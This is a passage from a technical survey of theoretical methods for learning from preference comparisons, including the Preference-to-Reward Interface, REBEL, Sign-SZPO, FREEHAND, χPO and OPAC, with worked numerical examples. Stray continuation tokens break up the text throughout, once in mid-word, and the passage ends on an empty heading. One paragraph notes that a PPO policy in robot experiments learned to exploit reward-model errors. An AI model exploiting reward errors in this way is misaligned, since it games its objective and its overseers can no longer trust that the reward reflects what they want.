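Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use comparisons to estimate numerical rewards, then leave the rest to an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their Preference-to-Reward Interface assumes a known link function and a class of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It works as follows:

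1. A random policy produces one trajectory, $\tau_0$, which stays fixed. The interface starts with a set containing every candidate reward function.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory $\tau$, the interface checks whether the functions in the set nearly agree on the gap between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$. If they do, it returns that gap without a human comparison.
3. If they disagree, people compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting the link function.
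4. It then removes the functions that fit the estimated gaps poorly.

In the egg example, let response C be the fixed trajectory. If people compare A with C 100 times and the Bradley–Terry model holds, A wins about 88 times, with a standard error of about 3. Inverting the logistic curve gives an estimated gap of roughly 1.7 to 2.3, and the true gap is 2. Because the interface returns gaps relative to C, all its rewards differ from the true ones by the same unknown amount, which doesn't change which policy is best.

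The reinforcement-learning algorithm must tolerate the remaining errors. It is $g(\varepsilon)$-robust if it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best even when the reward of any trajectory may be wrong by up to $g(\varepsilon)$. The errors can be systematic, but they must be small on every trajectory, including rare ones. When there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, algorithms typically tolerate errors of order $\varepsilon/H$ per step, where $H$ is the number of steps, because $H$ such errors add up to about $\varepsilon$.

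Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more episodes (complete runs of the task) than it would with true rewards. The number of human comparisons is of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\,g(\varepsilon)^2}$$

up to logarithms. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps. The number $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, roughly the number of times a new trajectory can surprise the learner before it has identified the reward function.

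The environment's complexity affects the number of episodes, while the reward function's complexity affects the number of comparisons. The table illustrates this for a ten-step task with $\varepsilon=0.1$, in which people compare single steps and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The figures ignore constants and logarithms.

| Task | Episodes | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 state–action pairs, any reward function | 10 million | 2.6 billion |
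| 100,000 state–action pairs, reward linear in five features | 10 billion | 6.5 million |

In the large task, the reward is simple, and the interface requires much less human work than labelling every episode. In the small task, the bound on comparisons is 260 times the number of episodes, so counting comparisons separately from episodes doesn't guarantee that the number of comparisons is small.

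Comparing whole trajectories can require much more data than comparing single steps. If total rewards range from 0 to 10, the logistic curve is so flat at the largest gaps that the factor $1/\alpha^2$ is nearly 500 million, compared with about 26 for single steps.

Wang and colleagues also describe a way to make any algorithm robust to errors of order $1/\mathcal{C}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of episodes it needs. With this method, the bound on the number of comparisons grows as $\mathcal{C}^2$. Their claim that human queries don't grow with the number of episodes therefore applies only to algorithms that tolerate larger errors.

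InstructGPT's developers instead fitted a complete reward model before training the policy. Wang and colleagues argue that without a good initial dataset, collecting the trajectories needed to fit such a model is at least as hard as the original reinforcement-learning problem. The interface avoids this extra exploration because it estimates rewards only for trajectories the algorithm has already produced.

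Modifying the algorithm itself can also save comparisons. Wang and colleagues do this with OMLE, which keeps every model of the environment that fits the data well and plans using the most optimistic one. With the interface, OMLE's bound on comparisons grows as $d^3$. Their modified version, P-OMLE, compares one new trajectory with $\tau_0$ in each round and uses the labels directly to rule out reward functions. Its bound grows in proportion to $d$, but also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

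The interface requires the repeated comparisons to be independent, which is unrealistic if one person answers them all. Wang and colleagues extend their method to rankings of $K$ trajectories, which in theory reduces the number of queries by a factor of about $K$, because a ranking that contains many copies of the same two trajectories provides many independent comparisons. But they doubt that a person would rank the copies independently.

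The link function must also be known. Wang and colleagues prove that if it is unknown, comparisons may not determine the best policy, even when there are only two possible link functions. The same is true if labellers always choose the trajectory with the higher reward, because the labels then contain no information about the size of the difference in reward.

### General preferences as a game between two copies

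When no reward function explains the preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that no other policy beats. They give each of two players a separate copy of the task, which the other player can't see or affect. When both have finished, one player receives the probability that people prefer its trajectory to the other's, and the other tries to minimise that probability. A policy that neither player can improve on is a von Neumann winner for the original task.

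If preferences depend only on the final states, the players can learn separately. Each runs an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change between episodes, because the other player's policy keeps changing. After each episode, a person compares the two final states, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. This extends SparringEXP4.P, in which two learners compete on single prompts, to many-step tasks.

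If each algorithm's regret over $n$ episodes is at most $b\sqrt n$, $16b^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate von Neumann winner. With $b=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 160,000 episodes. Each episode requires a human comparison, so the saving in labels from the Preference-to-Reward Interface doesn't apply here.

A language model's final state can include the whole text, so assuming that preferences depend only on the final state isn't restrictive for text. But there is then a state for every possible text, which is too many for algorithms that treat each state separately. For preferences that depend on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues adapt OMLE, which can handle large state spaces under further assumptions about the environment.

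### REBEL: regression on reward differences

In text generation, unlike in most many-step tasks, adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so choosing tokens one at a time is equivalent to choosing a complete response. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to reduce policy training to a series of regression problems.

In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ and a base policy $\mu$ each give a response to the same prompt, and a reward function scores both. (The base policy can be $\pi_t$ itself.) With $y$ and $y'$ as the two responses, the new policy minimises the average of

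$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the update. The first bracket resembles DPO's score gap, with the current policy in place of the reference policy, and $Z(x)$ cancels from it for the same reason. The difference is that DPO fits this gap to a label, while REBEL fits it to the size of the reward gap.

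If the regression is perfect, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For the egg prompt with $\eta=1$, the probability of A rises from 0.20 to 0.53, 0.80 and then 0.93. Each round penalises movement away from the latest policy rather than the original one, so the policy approaches the one that maximises expected reward alone.

Real regressions aren't perfect. Suppose the mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ in every round, measured on the kinds of responses used for training. Gao and colleagues prove that, after $T$ rounds and with a suitable $\eta$, at least one of the policies has a regret of order

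$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon}$$

compared with any chosen policy $\pi^*$. Here $C$ is the largest value of $\pi^*/\mu$, so the guarantee is useful only against policies whose responses $\mu$ gives reasonably often. With 100 rounds, $C=100$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, each term is 0.1. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of possible responses, because one response in each pair comes from the current policy.

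REBEL needs a numerical reward for every response it samples, so it doesn't turn human comparisons into a policy by itself. In the language experiments, the rewards came from a reward model trained on preferences. The theorem bounds regret measured with the supplied reward, so any error from the reward model must be added to that bound.

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models of three sizes. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones.

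| Model size | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 68.4% | – | 77.6% | 78.1% |

The most useful comparison is with iterative DPO, which also sampled new responses and scored them with a reward model, but used only which response scored higher, not by how much. REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 percentage points suggests that using the size of the gap helps, although the two methods also have different loss functions. REBEL's lead over PPO is smaller and almost disappears for the largest model, where the PPO result comes from another research group. REBEL used less time and memory than PPO, which has to train a second network to predict rewards.

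In a chat experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and with one round of REBEL on the same pairs of responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, REBEL's win rate was 48.3% and DPO's 44.9% after an adjustment for length, and 41.8% and 41.6% without it. The advantage from knowing the size of the reward gap between responses therefore depends on whether the win rates are adjusted for length. A second round raised both of REBEL's win rates, but its score on another benchmark, Arena Hard, fell from 34.5 to 30.4, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting.

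### When fitting differences helps

REBEL compares responses in pairs to remove $Z(x)$, but developers who have numerical rewards could also fit a reward model to individual scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when it is better to fit differences between responses to the same prompt.

They assume that the true reward is $f^*(x,y)+b^*(x)$. The model can represent $f^*$ but may not be able to represent $b^*$, which depends only on the prompt. For example, answers to easy questions may get high scores regardless of how they compare with each other. The $b^*$ term affects every score, but it cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

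Suppose a model predicts reward from length using a straight line. One prompt is easy, and its answers have lengths 1 and 2 and rewards 9 and 10. The other is hard, and its answers have lengths 5 and 6 and rewards 1 and 2. For each prompt, the longer answer's reward is higher by 1. Fitting all four rewards gives a slope of −1.8, because the hard prompt has longer answers and lower rewards, so the model picks the worse answer to both prompts. Fitting the differences in reward and length between each prompt's two answers gives the correct slope of 1.

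For a finite class of reward functions, the error bound for fitting separate scores includes twice the model's approximation error, which more data does not reduce. Fitting differences removes this term. Lee and colleagues also construct a problem in which fitting separate scores fails, while fitting differences finds the best policy with probability approaching one as the number of prompts grows.

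Score differences can be less informative than the scores themselves when the model fits the scores well. If responses to the same prompt nearly always share the feature that determines reward, their differences provide little information about its effect, and scores from different prompts provide more. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses each, fitting individual scores had lower regret in every trial when there was no prompt-only term. When responses with the less common value of that feature made up 2% of the data, fitting differences became better as the prompt-only term grew.

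The researchers also trained linear reward models to choose among responses from Llama 3.2 3B, using 800 training prompts and scores from three existing reward models. Fitting differences gave clearly lower regret with all three when each prompt had at least 64 scored responses. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 10% to 24%. Human-labelled datasets such as InstructGPT's have far fewer responses per prompt, so these results don't establish that fitting differences has an advantage on such datasets.

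This choice arises only when developers have numerical scores. Human comparisons already concern differences between responses, and any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in a Bradley–Terry reward model. Lee and colleagues analyse squared loss and leave open whether a similar trade-off applies to logistic loss.

### Learning only which policy is better

The Preference-to-Reward Interface and REBEL need the size of reward gaps. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses comparisons only to decide which of two policies is better, so it works without a known link function or a fitted reward model.

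The policy's parameters form a vector $\theta$. In each iteration, the algorithm chooses a random direction $v$ and makes a changed policy with parameters $\theta+\mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small positive number. Each policy produces $N$ batches of $D$ trajectories. The batches are paired, one from each policy, and a labeller says which batch in each pair is better on average. If the changed policy wins most of these comparisons, the algorithm moves $\theta$ a short distance along $v$. Otherwise it moves $\theta$ the same distance in the opposite direction.

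To see why this works, let $V(\theta)$ be the policy's expected total reward. For a small change,

$$V(\theta+\mu v)-V(\theta)\approx\mu\,\langle\nabla V(\theta),v\rangle$$

where $\nabla V(\theta)$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. Suppose the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the random direction is $(1,-1)$. The product is $3-4=-1$, so the changed policy is worse and the algorithm moves along $(-1,1)$. This isn't the steepest way up, but it does increase the expected reward. The vote reveals the sign of the product without revealing its size.

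Comparing batches also deals with random outcomes. The policy that earned 1 a tenth of the time loses most single comparisons, but a batch of 50 of its runs has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one success, which is enough to give it the higher average. Wang and colleagues' impossibility results for unknown links concern comparisons between single trajectories, so they don't rule out this approach. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may find it hard to judge the average quality of a large batch.

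After $T$ iterations with well-chosen settings, the expected size of the gradient at a randomly selected iteration is of order

$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D^*}\right)$$

up to logarithms, where $d$ is now the number of parameters. The slope of the link function at zero, $\sigma'(0)$, measures how well labellers can distinguish batches of similar quality, and it is ¼ for the Bradley–Terry model. The last term, $\varepsilon_D^*$, is the smallest difference in value that comparisons of batches can reliably detect. It is at most of order $H/\sqrt D$.

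A small gradient means that small changes to the policy's parameters barely affect its expected reward. The policy may be the best one, but it may also be only a local optimum or lie on a plateau of poor policies. The regret bounds for REBEL and the Preference-to-Reward Interface rule out the last two possibilities when their assumptions hold, but the guarantee for Sign-SZPO doesn't.

The bound also requires a very large number of comparisons for neural networks. For a network with 5,000 parameters under the Bradley–Terry model, reducing the middle term to 0.1 takes about 4 trillion comparisons per iteration, ignoring constants. For a fixed accuracy, this number grows with the square of the number of parameters.

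Zhang and Ying got good results with far fewer comparisons on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each iteration used one computer-generated preference between two trajectories. The table shows the final policies' average total reward over 50 runs. ZPG is a similar algorithm that also estimates the size of the difference, using an assumed logistic link.

| Robot | True link | Online DPO | Reward model and PPO | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
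|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Logistic | 537 | 9 | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah | Linear | 305 | −37 | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper | Logistic | 1,250 | 195 | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper | Linear | 1,213 | 195 | 2,831 | 3,006 |

When the true link was logistic, ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO because its assumption was correct. When the link was linear, ZPG's reward fell by about 250 to 390, while Sign-SZPO's fell by about 50. The comparison with PPO is less informative because PPO's final policies were worse than its starting policy. Zhang and Ying attribute this to errors in the reward model that the policy learned to exploit.

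Zhang and Ying describe the experiments as a proof of concept rather than a test with people. The robots' movements were mostly deterministic, so a single trajectory gave a good estimate of a policy's average reward. The experiments therefore don't show how many trajectories labellers would have to compare at once when outcomes vary widely.

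## Data coverage and the other conditions behind the guarantees

A policy can exploit errors in a reward model, as PPO probably did in the robot experiments, even if the reward model orders nearly every collected pair correctly. This happens when the policy gives responses that rarely appear in the data. Guarantees for learning from comparisons therefore need a condition on data coverage.

### An accurate reward model with one bad mistake

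*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example with one prompt and four possible responses. The table shows this example for a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, where both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and excellent | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
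| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Common and poor | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

There is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in any of the 1,000 comparisons. In that case, the true and mistaken rewards fit the labels equally well, so the learner may choose the mistaken one. The mistaken reward would still order at least 99.8% of new pairs correctly, because few pairs include a rare response. But a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response under it would give the bad response every time and earn 0, while the reference policy earns 0.25.

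No algorithm could learn from these data to give the excellent response, because nothing in them distinguishes it from the bad one. But the safe response appears in about three quarters of the comparisons, so it is reasonable to expect an algorithm to learn a policy that does about as well as always giving the safe response.

### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Huang and colleagues measure the coverage of a policy $\pi$ by

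$$\mathcal{C}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. A lower value means better coverage. It is 1 for the reference policy, 2 for always giving the safe response and 2,000 for always giving either rare one. For the egg prompt, it is 5 for always answering A and 1.75 for the penalised optimum with $\beta=1$.

This ratio limits how far a reward model's accuracy on the data carries over to another policy. Let $e$ be the error in the estimated reward. Reweighting the reference policy's responses and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

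$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e\right]\right|\le\sqrt{\mathcal{C}(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

The mistaken reward has a mean squared error of 0.001 on the reference policy's responses. The bound therefore allows an error of 0.045 in the value of always giving the safe response, and 1.41 for always giving the bad one, where the actual error is 1. (Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the full proofs measure each error relative to a second response.)

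A policy that maximises the estimated reward can be worse than a good policy because the reward model may underestimate the good policy's reward or overestimate the chosen policy's. Coverage of the good policy limits the underestimation. Overestimation is harder to limit because nobody knows in advance which policy the learner will choose, and the learner tends to choose one whose reward is overestimated. Without protection against this, the guarantee requires good coverage of every policy in the class. In the example, the number of comparisons needed is then proportional to 2,000 instead of 2.

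### Acting on a cautious estimate

Pessimism removes the need to cover every policy. The learner judges each policy by a low but plausible estimate of its reward, so a policy can't look good merely because the data say little about it. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called FREEHAND, which works from a fixed dataset:

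1. It finds the reward function that makes the labels most probable.
2. It keeps every reward function in the class that explains the labels almost as well.
3. For each policy, it finds the function in this set that gives the policy the smallest advantage over a reference source of responses, such as the one that produced the data. It then chooses the policy whose smallest advantage is largest.

In the four-response example, the set contains both the true and the mistaken reward. Always giving the safe response earns 0.5 under either reward, and no policy can guarantee more. Always giving one particular rare response earns 0 under one of the two rewards.

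FREEHAND subtracts the reference source's reward in the third step because the labels don't determine the absolute level of reward. After the subtraction, copying the reference source has an advantage of zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy's smallest advantage can't be negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the source of the data if the set contains the true reward.

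For a finite class of reward functions $\mathcal{R}$, the regret against any target policy is at most of order

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the largest ratio between the target's probability of a response and the data's, and $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function. The theorem requires a known link and a class that contains the true reward. With a million reward functions, rewards between 0 and 1, $\mathcal{C}=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, a regret of 0.1 takes about 220,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

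Zhan and colleagues also give a finer measure of coverage that depends on the class of reward functions. If reward is linear in a few features, comparisons between some responses can determine the reward of others that never appear in the data. This matters for text because almost any long response is new. But such extrapolation makes the result depend more heavily on the assumption that the class contains the true reward.

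The third step is computationally hard in general because it searches over policies and, for each policy, over reward functions. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty for fitting the labels badly, which is easier to optimise.

### χ²-preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build the caution into a penalty on the policy. For any $\beta>0$, the bound on the error in a policy's estimated value satisfies

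$$\sqrt{\mathcal{C}(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}\;\le\;\beta\,\mathcal{C}(\pi)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}{4\beta}$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so subtracting $\beta\,\mathcal{C}(\pi)$ from the estimated reward gives a score that exceeds the policy's true reward by at most a fixed amount, however badly the data cover the policy. $\mathcal{C}(\pi)$ is the χ²-divergence, up to a constant and a factor of 2.

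The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference probability, so it increases much more slowly than the χ² penalty as the policy moves away from the data. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding the χ² penalty reduces this limit to order $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limits are about 485 million and, ignoring constants, 21.

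χ²-preference optimization (χPO) changes one line of DPO. Where DPO scores a response by $\beta\log u$, with $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, χPO scores it by

$$\beta\,(u+\log u)$$

and uses the gap between two such scores in the logistic loss, after clipping extreme gaps. The term $u$ comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty that χPO retains so that every response keeps a positive probability, which the derivation needs.

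The table shows the results of both methods on the four-response example when the learner has fitted the mistaken reward. The shortfall is the true reward lost relative to always giving the safe response.

| $\beta$ | DPO: probability of bad response | DPO: shortfall | χPO: probability of bad response | χPO: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.2% | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
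| 0.10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

DPO does better at $\beta=0.15$, because χPO's stronger penalty keeps it too close to the reference policy. With the best $\beta$ for each method, the shortfall is about 0.03 for DPO and 0.003 for χPO. Careful tuning therefore partly fixes DPO's problem here, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no choice of $\beta$ helps. They show that adding a supervised loss to DPO, as other researchers have proposed, also fails in that example.

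The example also reproduces a puzzling effect that developers have seen, where DPO lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The safe response never loses to a better one in the data, but at $\beta=0.05$ its probability falls from 50% to 4%, and the lost probability goes to a response that isn't in the data.

χPO's regret against any policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

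$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $V_{\max}$ limits the score gaps that policies in the class can imply. The theorem requires the Bradley–Terry model and a class that contains the best policy under the combined penalty. It also requires a value of $\beta$ that depends on $\mathcal{C}(\pi^*)$, which developers don't know. A choice that doesn't use this information replaces $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}(\pi^*)}$ with $\mathcal{C}(\pi^*)$.

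With the same numbers as for FREEHAND and $V_{\max}=2R_{\max}$, the χPO bound requires about 1.8 million comparisons, compared with FREEHAND's 220,000. If the largest reward is 2, it requires 400 million. χPO is far easier to run than FREEHAND, but its guarantee worsens faster as the reward range grows.

Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences need not come from a reward function, no algorithm can have a guarantee that relies only on good coverage of a single policy. Intuitively, a learner can't tell whether a policy is unbeaten without some information about its possible opponents. They give a self-play version of χPO that works under a coverage condition stronger than covering one policy but weaker than covering every policy.

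### Whole trajectories or single steps

In a many-step task or a long text, the ratio for the whole sequence is the product of the ratios for its steps. Suppose the data come from choosing between two actions by coin flip at each step, while the target policy always takes the better action. The data contain the better action half the time, so the ratio is 2 for each step and $2^H$ for a complete run of $H$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 steps.

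Ordinary reinforcement learning from fixed data usually needs only step-level coverage, because the learner receives a reward for each step. A human comparison of two complete runs doesn't show which steps were responsible for the preference. Zhan and colleagues prove that step-level coverage can be insufficient for learning from such comparisons, even when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards.

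Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that step-level coverage is enough when both runs in each comparison come from the same Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Their key lemma shows that when a per-step error is summed along a run of $H$ steps, the mean squared total under another policy is at most order $H^3\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{step}}$ times that under the data policy. Here $\mathcal{C}_{\text{step}}$ is the largest ratio, at any step, of the other policy's probability of reaching a state and taking an action there to the data policy's.

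An error early in a run could cancel a later one, leaving a small total error. The Markov assumption limits this because runs with different beginnings can reach the same state, and what follows depends only on that state. If the error before the state varied much between runs, the later error couldn't cancel it every time, so the total would vary too. A small total error in the data therefore means that the errors before and after each frequently visited state are each nearly constant. Step-level coverage limits how often the target policy can visit the remaining states.

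A two-step task shows what can go wrong without this assumption. Suppose the program can go left or right at each step, and the dataset contains only the runs left–right and right–left. Each action appears half the time at each step, so step-level coverage is good. But the two runs tie whether left earns 1 more than right at both steps or 1 less, so no number of comparisons between them can reveal whether left–left or right–right is better. A Markov policy that sometimes went left and sometimes right at each step would have produced all four runs. This difference in the data probably explains why the two theorems reach opposite conclusions.

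If the ratio is 2 per step and constants are ignored, $H^3\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{step}}$ is smaller than $2^H$ only when there are at least 12 steps. At 100 steps, $H^3\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{step}}$ is 2 million, while $2^H$ is about $10^{30}$. Jia and colleagues apply the lemma to reward models fitted to comparisons and to DPO. The DPO result assumes that actions have predictable effects, and it measures regret in the penalised objective. Both bounds require step-level coverage of every policy and contain a term exponential in the reward range.

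The result doesn't help with ordinary text generation. When a language model writes one token at a time, the state is all the text so far. The last state and token together contain the complete response, so the ratio at the last step is the ratio for the whole text. Jia and colleagues point this out and suggest robotics as a better application, because different movements can lead to the same position.

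Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reduce the requirement to step-level coverage of the best policy alone. Their algorithm, OPAC, searches for a reward function and value estimates that are consistent with the data but unfavourable to the current policy. It then gives more probability to actions with higher estimated values and repeats both steps. The final policy uses one of the policies from these rounds, chosen at random at the start of each run.

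OPAC's regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{\mathcal{C}_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)/n}$, times constants that depend on the comparison model. Those constants could be large because total rewards range from 0 to $H$, and the slope of the standard logistic curve at a gap of $H$ is about $e^{-H}$. The theorem also requires a class of value functions that is closed, at least approximately, under the calculation that adds one step's reward to the expected value of the next state. This is a stronger assumption than being able to represent the true reward.

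Ren and Xie also study data that give each run's total reward, possibly with noise, instead of a comparison. For such data they prove that the $H^2/\sqrt n$ rate is the best possible, so reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs. The hard case in the proof has only two actions and predictable transitions, so the difficulty comes from having to infer each step's reward from a single total.

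Ren and Xie extend OPAC to some tasks where the outcome isn't a sum of the rewards for the steps. The number of runs still grows only as a power of $H$, provided that the learner knows how the rewards combine and that the outcomes and value calculations preserve enough information about each step's reward. Other outcomes lose too much of this information. If a run succeeds only when every step is right, as with a mathematical proof, almost every run may fail, and the label doesn't show how many steps were wrong. The learner may then need a number of runs that grows as $2^H$. For 30 steps, Ren and Xie's bound requires at least 268 million runs to get an expected regret below 1/8.

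### The cost of large reward gaps

The exponential factors in these bounds come from the flat ends of the logistic curve. The better response wins 99.995% of comparisons when the gap is 10 and 99.998% when it is 11, so a learner would need a very large number of labels to tell the two gaps apart. After $n$ comparisons of a pair with gap $z$, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{z}+2+e^{-z}}{n}}$$

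The expression $e^z+2+e^{-z}$ is also the $\kappa$ in FREEHAND's bound when $z$ is the largest possible gap. It is about 5 for a gap of 1 and 22,000 for a gap of 10, and the number of comparisons FREEHAND requires grows with $\kappa^2$.

Huang et al. and Jia et al. both regard this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. It does seem hard to avoid when the learner must use pairs that someone else collected, but a learner that can request comparisons doesn't have to use such uninformative pairs.

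Suppose two good answers have rewards of 10 and 9.5, and a poor one has a reward of 0. The learner must estimate the gap between the good answers with a standard error of 0.25. Comparing each of them with the poor answer takes about 570,000 comparisons per good answer, because both win almost every time. Comparing the good answers with each other takes 68 comparisons.

Preference-based exploration compares new candidates with a response that already looks good. This comparison response improves during training, so comparisons with promising candidates are close and their labels are informative. If a candidate loses nearly every comparison, its exact reward remains uncertain, but the learner doesn't need a precise estimate for a bad candidate. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits* uses this approach to keep the exponential out of the main term of its bound.

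The method requires fresh labels as the policy changes. It also requires the learner to find good responses to use as opponents. If the reference policy almost never produces such responses, choosing informative pairs doesn't solve the coverage problem.

### Faster rates from the KL penalty

Regret in plain reward usually shrinks in proportion to the reward model's error, and so as $1/\sqrt n$. Regret in the penalised objective shrinks in proportion to the square of the error. To see why, recall that this regret is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from $\pi_\beta$. If $\hat\pi$ is the exact optimum for an estimated reward with error $e$, the logarithm of $\hat\pi/\pi_\beta$ is $e/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. The KL divergence between two similar distributions is about half the variance of this logarithm, so

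$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(e)}{2\beta}$$

where the variance is taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Suppose the reward model overrates answer B to the egg prompt by 0.2 when $\beta=1$. The penalised regret is 0.0044. Halving the error to 0.1 reduces the regret to 0.0011, a quarter as much. Since the mean squared error shrinks as $1/n$, so does the regret, and reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons.

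This is because the policy is smooth. A small error changes its probabilities only slightly, and near the optimum of the penalised objective, a slight change worsens the objective very little. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response can switch completely to another response after a tiny change in the scores.

The approximation holds only when the errors are small compared with $\beta$. The ordinary $1/\sqrt n$ bound is better until the number of comparisons reaches the order of $1/\beta^2$, times a factor for the complexity of the reward class. Beyond that, the fast rate is better. Reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 therefore increases the number of comparisons needed for the fast rate a hundredfold.

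The reward model also has to be accurate on the responses that $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_\beta$ produce, which again depends on coverage. For rewards between 0 and $R$, every penalised optimum assigns each response a probability between $e^{-R/\beta}$ and $e^{R/\beta}$ times its reference probability. The penalty therefore guarantees that every policy the learner might choose has a coverage ratio of at most $e^{R/\beta}$.

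Wu and colleagues use this property in their work on greedy sampling. The greedy method fits the preferences, computes the penalised optimum for the fit, and samples from that policy. It does not inflate the estimated rewards of uncertain responses, as algorithms for live learning usually do to encourage exploration, or deflate them, as algorithms for fixed data usually do. Wu and colleagues prove that it still reaches the $1/\varepsilon$ rate, with general preferences as well as the Bradley–Terry model.

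This is consistent with the four-response example, in which DPO follows the fitted reward and does badly because $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=1$, the mistaken reward would raise the bad response's probability only from 0.05% to 0.1%. The greedy result applies to the penalised objective with $\beta$ fixed. Huang and colleagues measure success by plain reward, which requires reducing $\beta$ as the dataset grows.

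### Why plain reward is no faster to learn

With $\beta$ fixed, the policy converges to $\pi_\beta$, which is not the policy with the highest reward. For the egg prompt with $\beta=1$, even a perfect learner has a plain regret of 0.65.

Let $L$ be the KL divergence from the reference policy of the policy that always gives the best response. For a single prompt, $L$ is the logarithm of 1 divided by that response's reference probability. The definition of the penalised objective implies that

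$$\text{plain regret}\;\le\;\beta L+\text{penalised regret}$$

To bring the plain regret down to $\varepsilon$, the learner can set $\beta=\varepsilon/(2L)$ and reduce the penalised regret to $\varepsilon/2$. The penalised regret is of order $1/(\beta n)$, so this takes on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)=2L/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, which is again the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

This calculation leaves out the greedy bound's coverage factor, which is $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. If the reference policy gives the best response a fifth of the time and $\varepsilon=0.1$, then $\beta$ has to be about 0.03. The factor is then about $10^{14}$, which makes the bound far worse than those for ordinary methods. Developers who want to stay near the reference policy for its own sake benefit from the fast rate, but those who use the penalty only to guard against reward errors don't get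 the same benefit.

### Exponential rates when one response is clearly better

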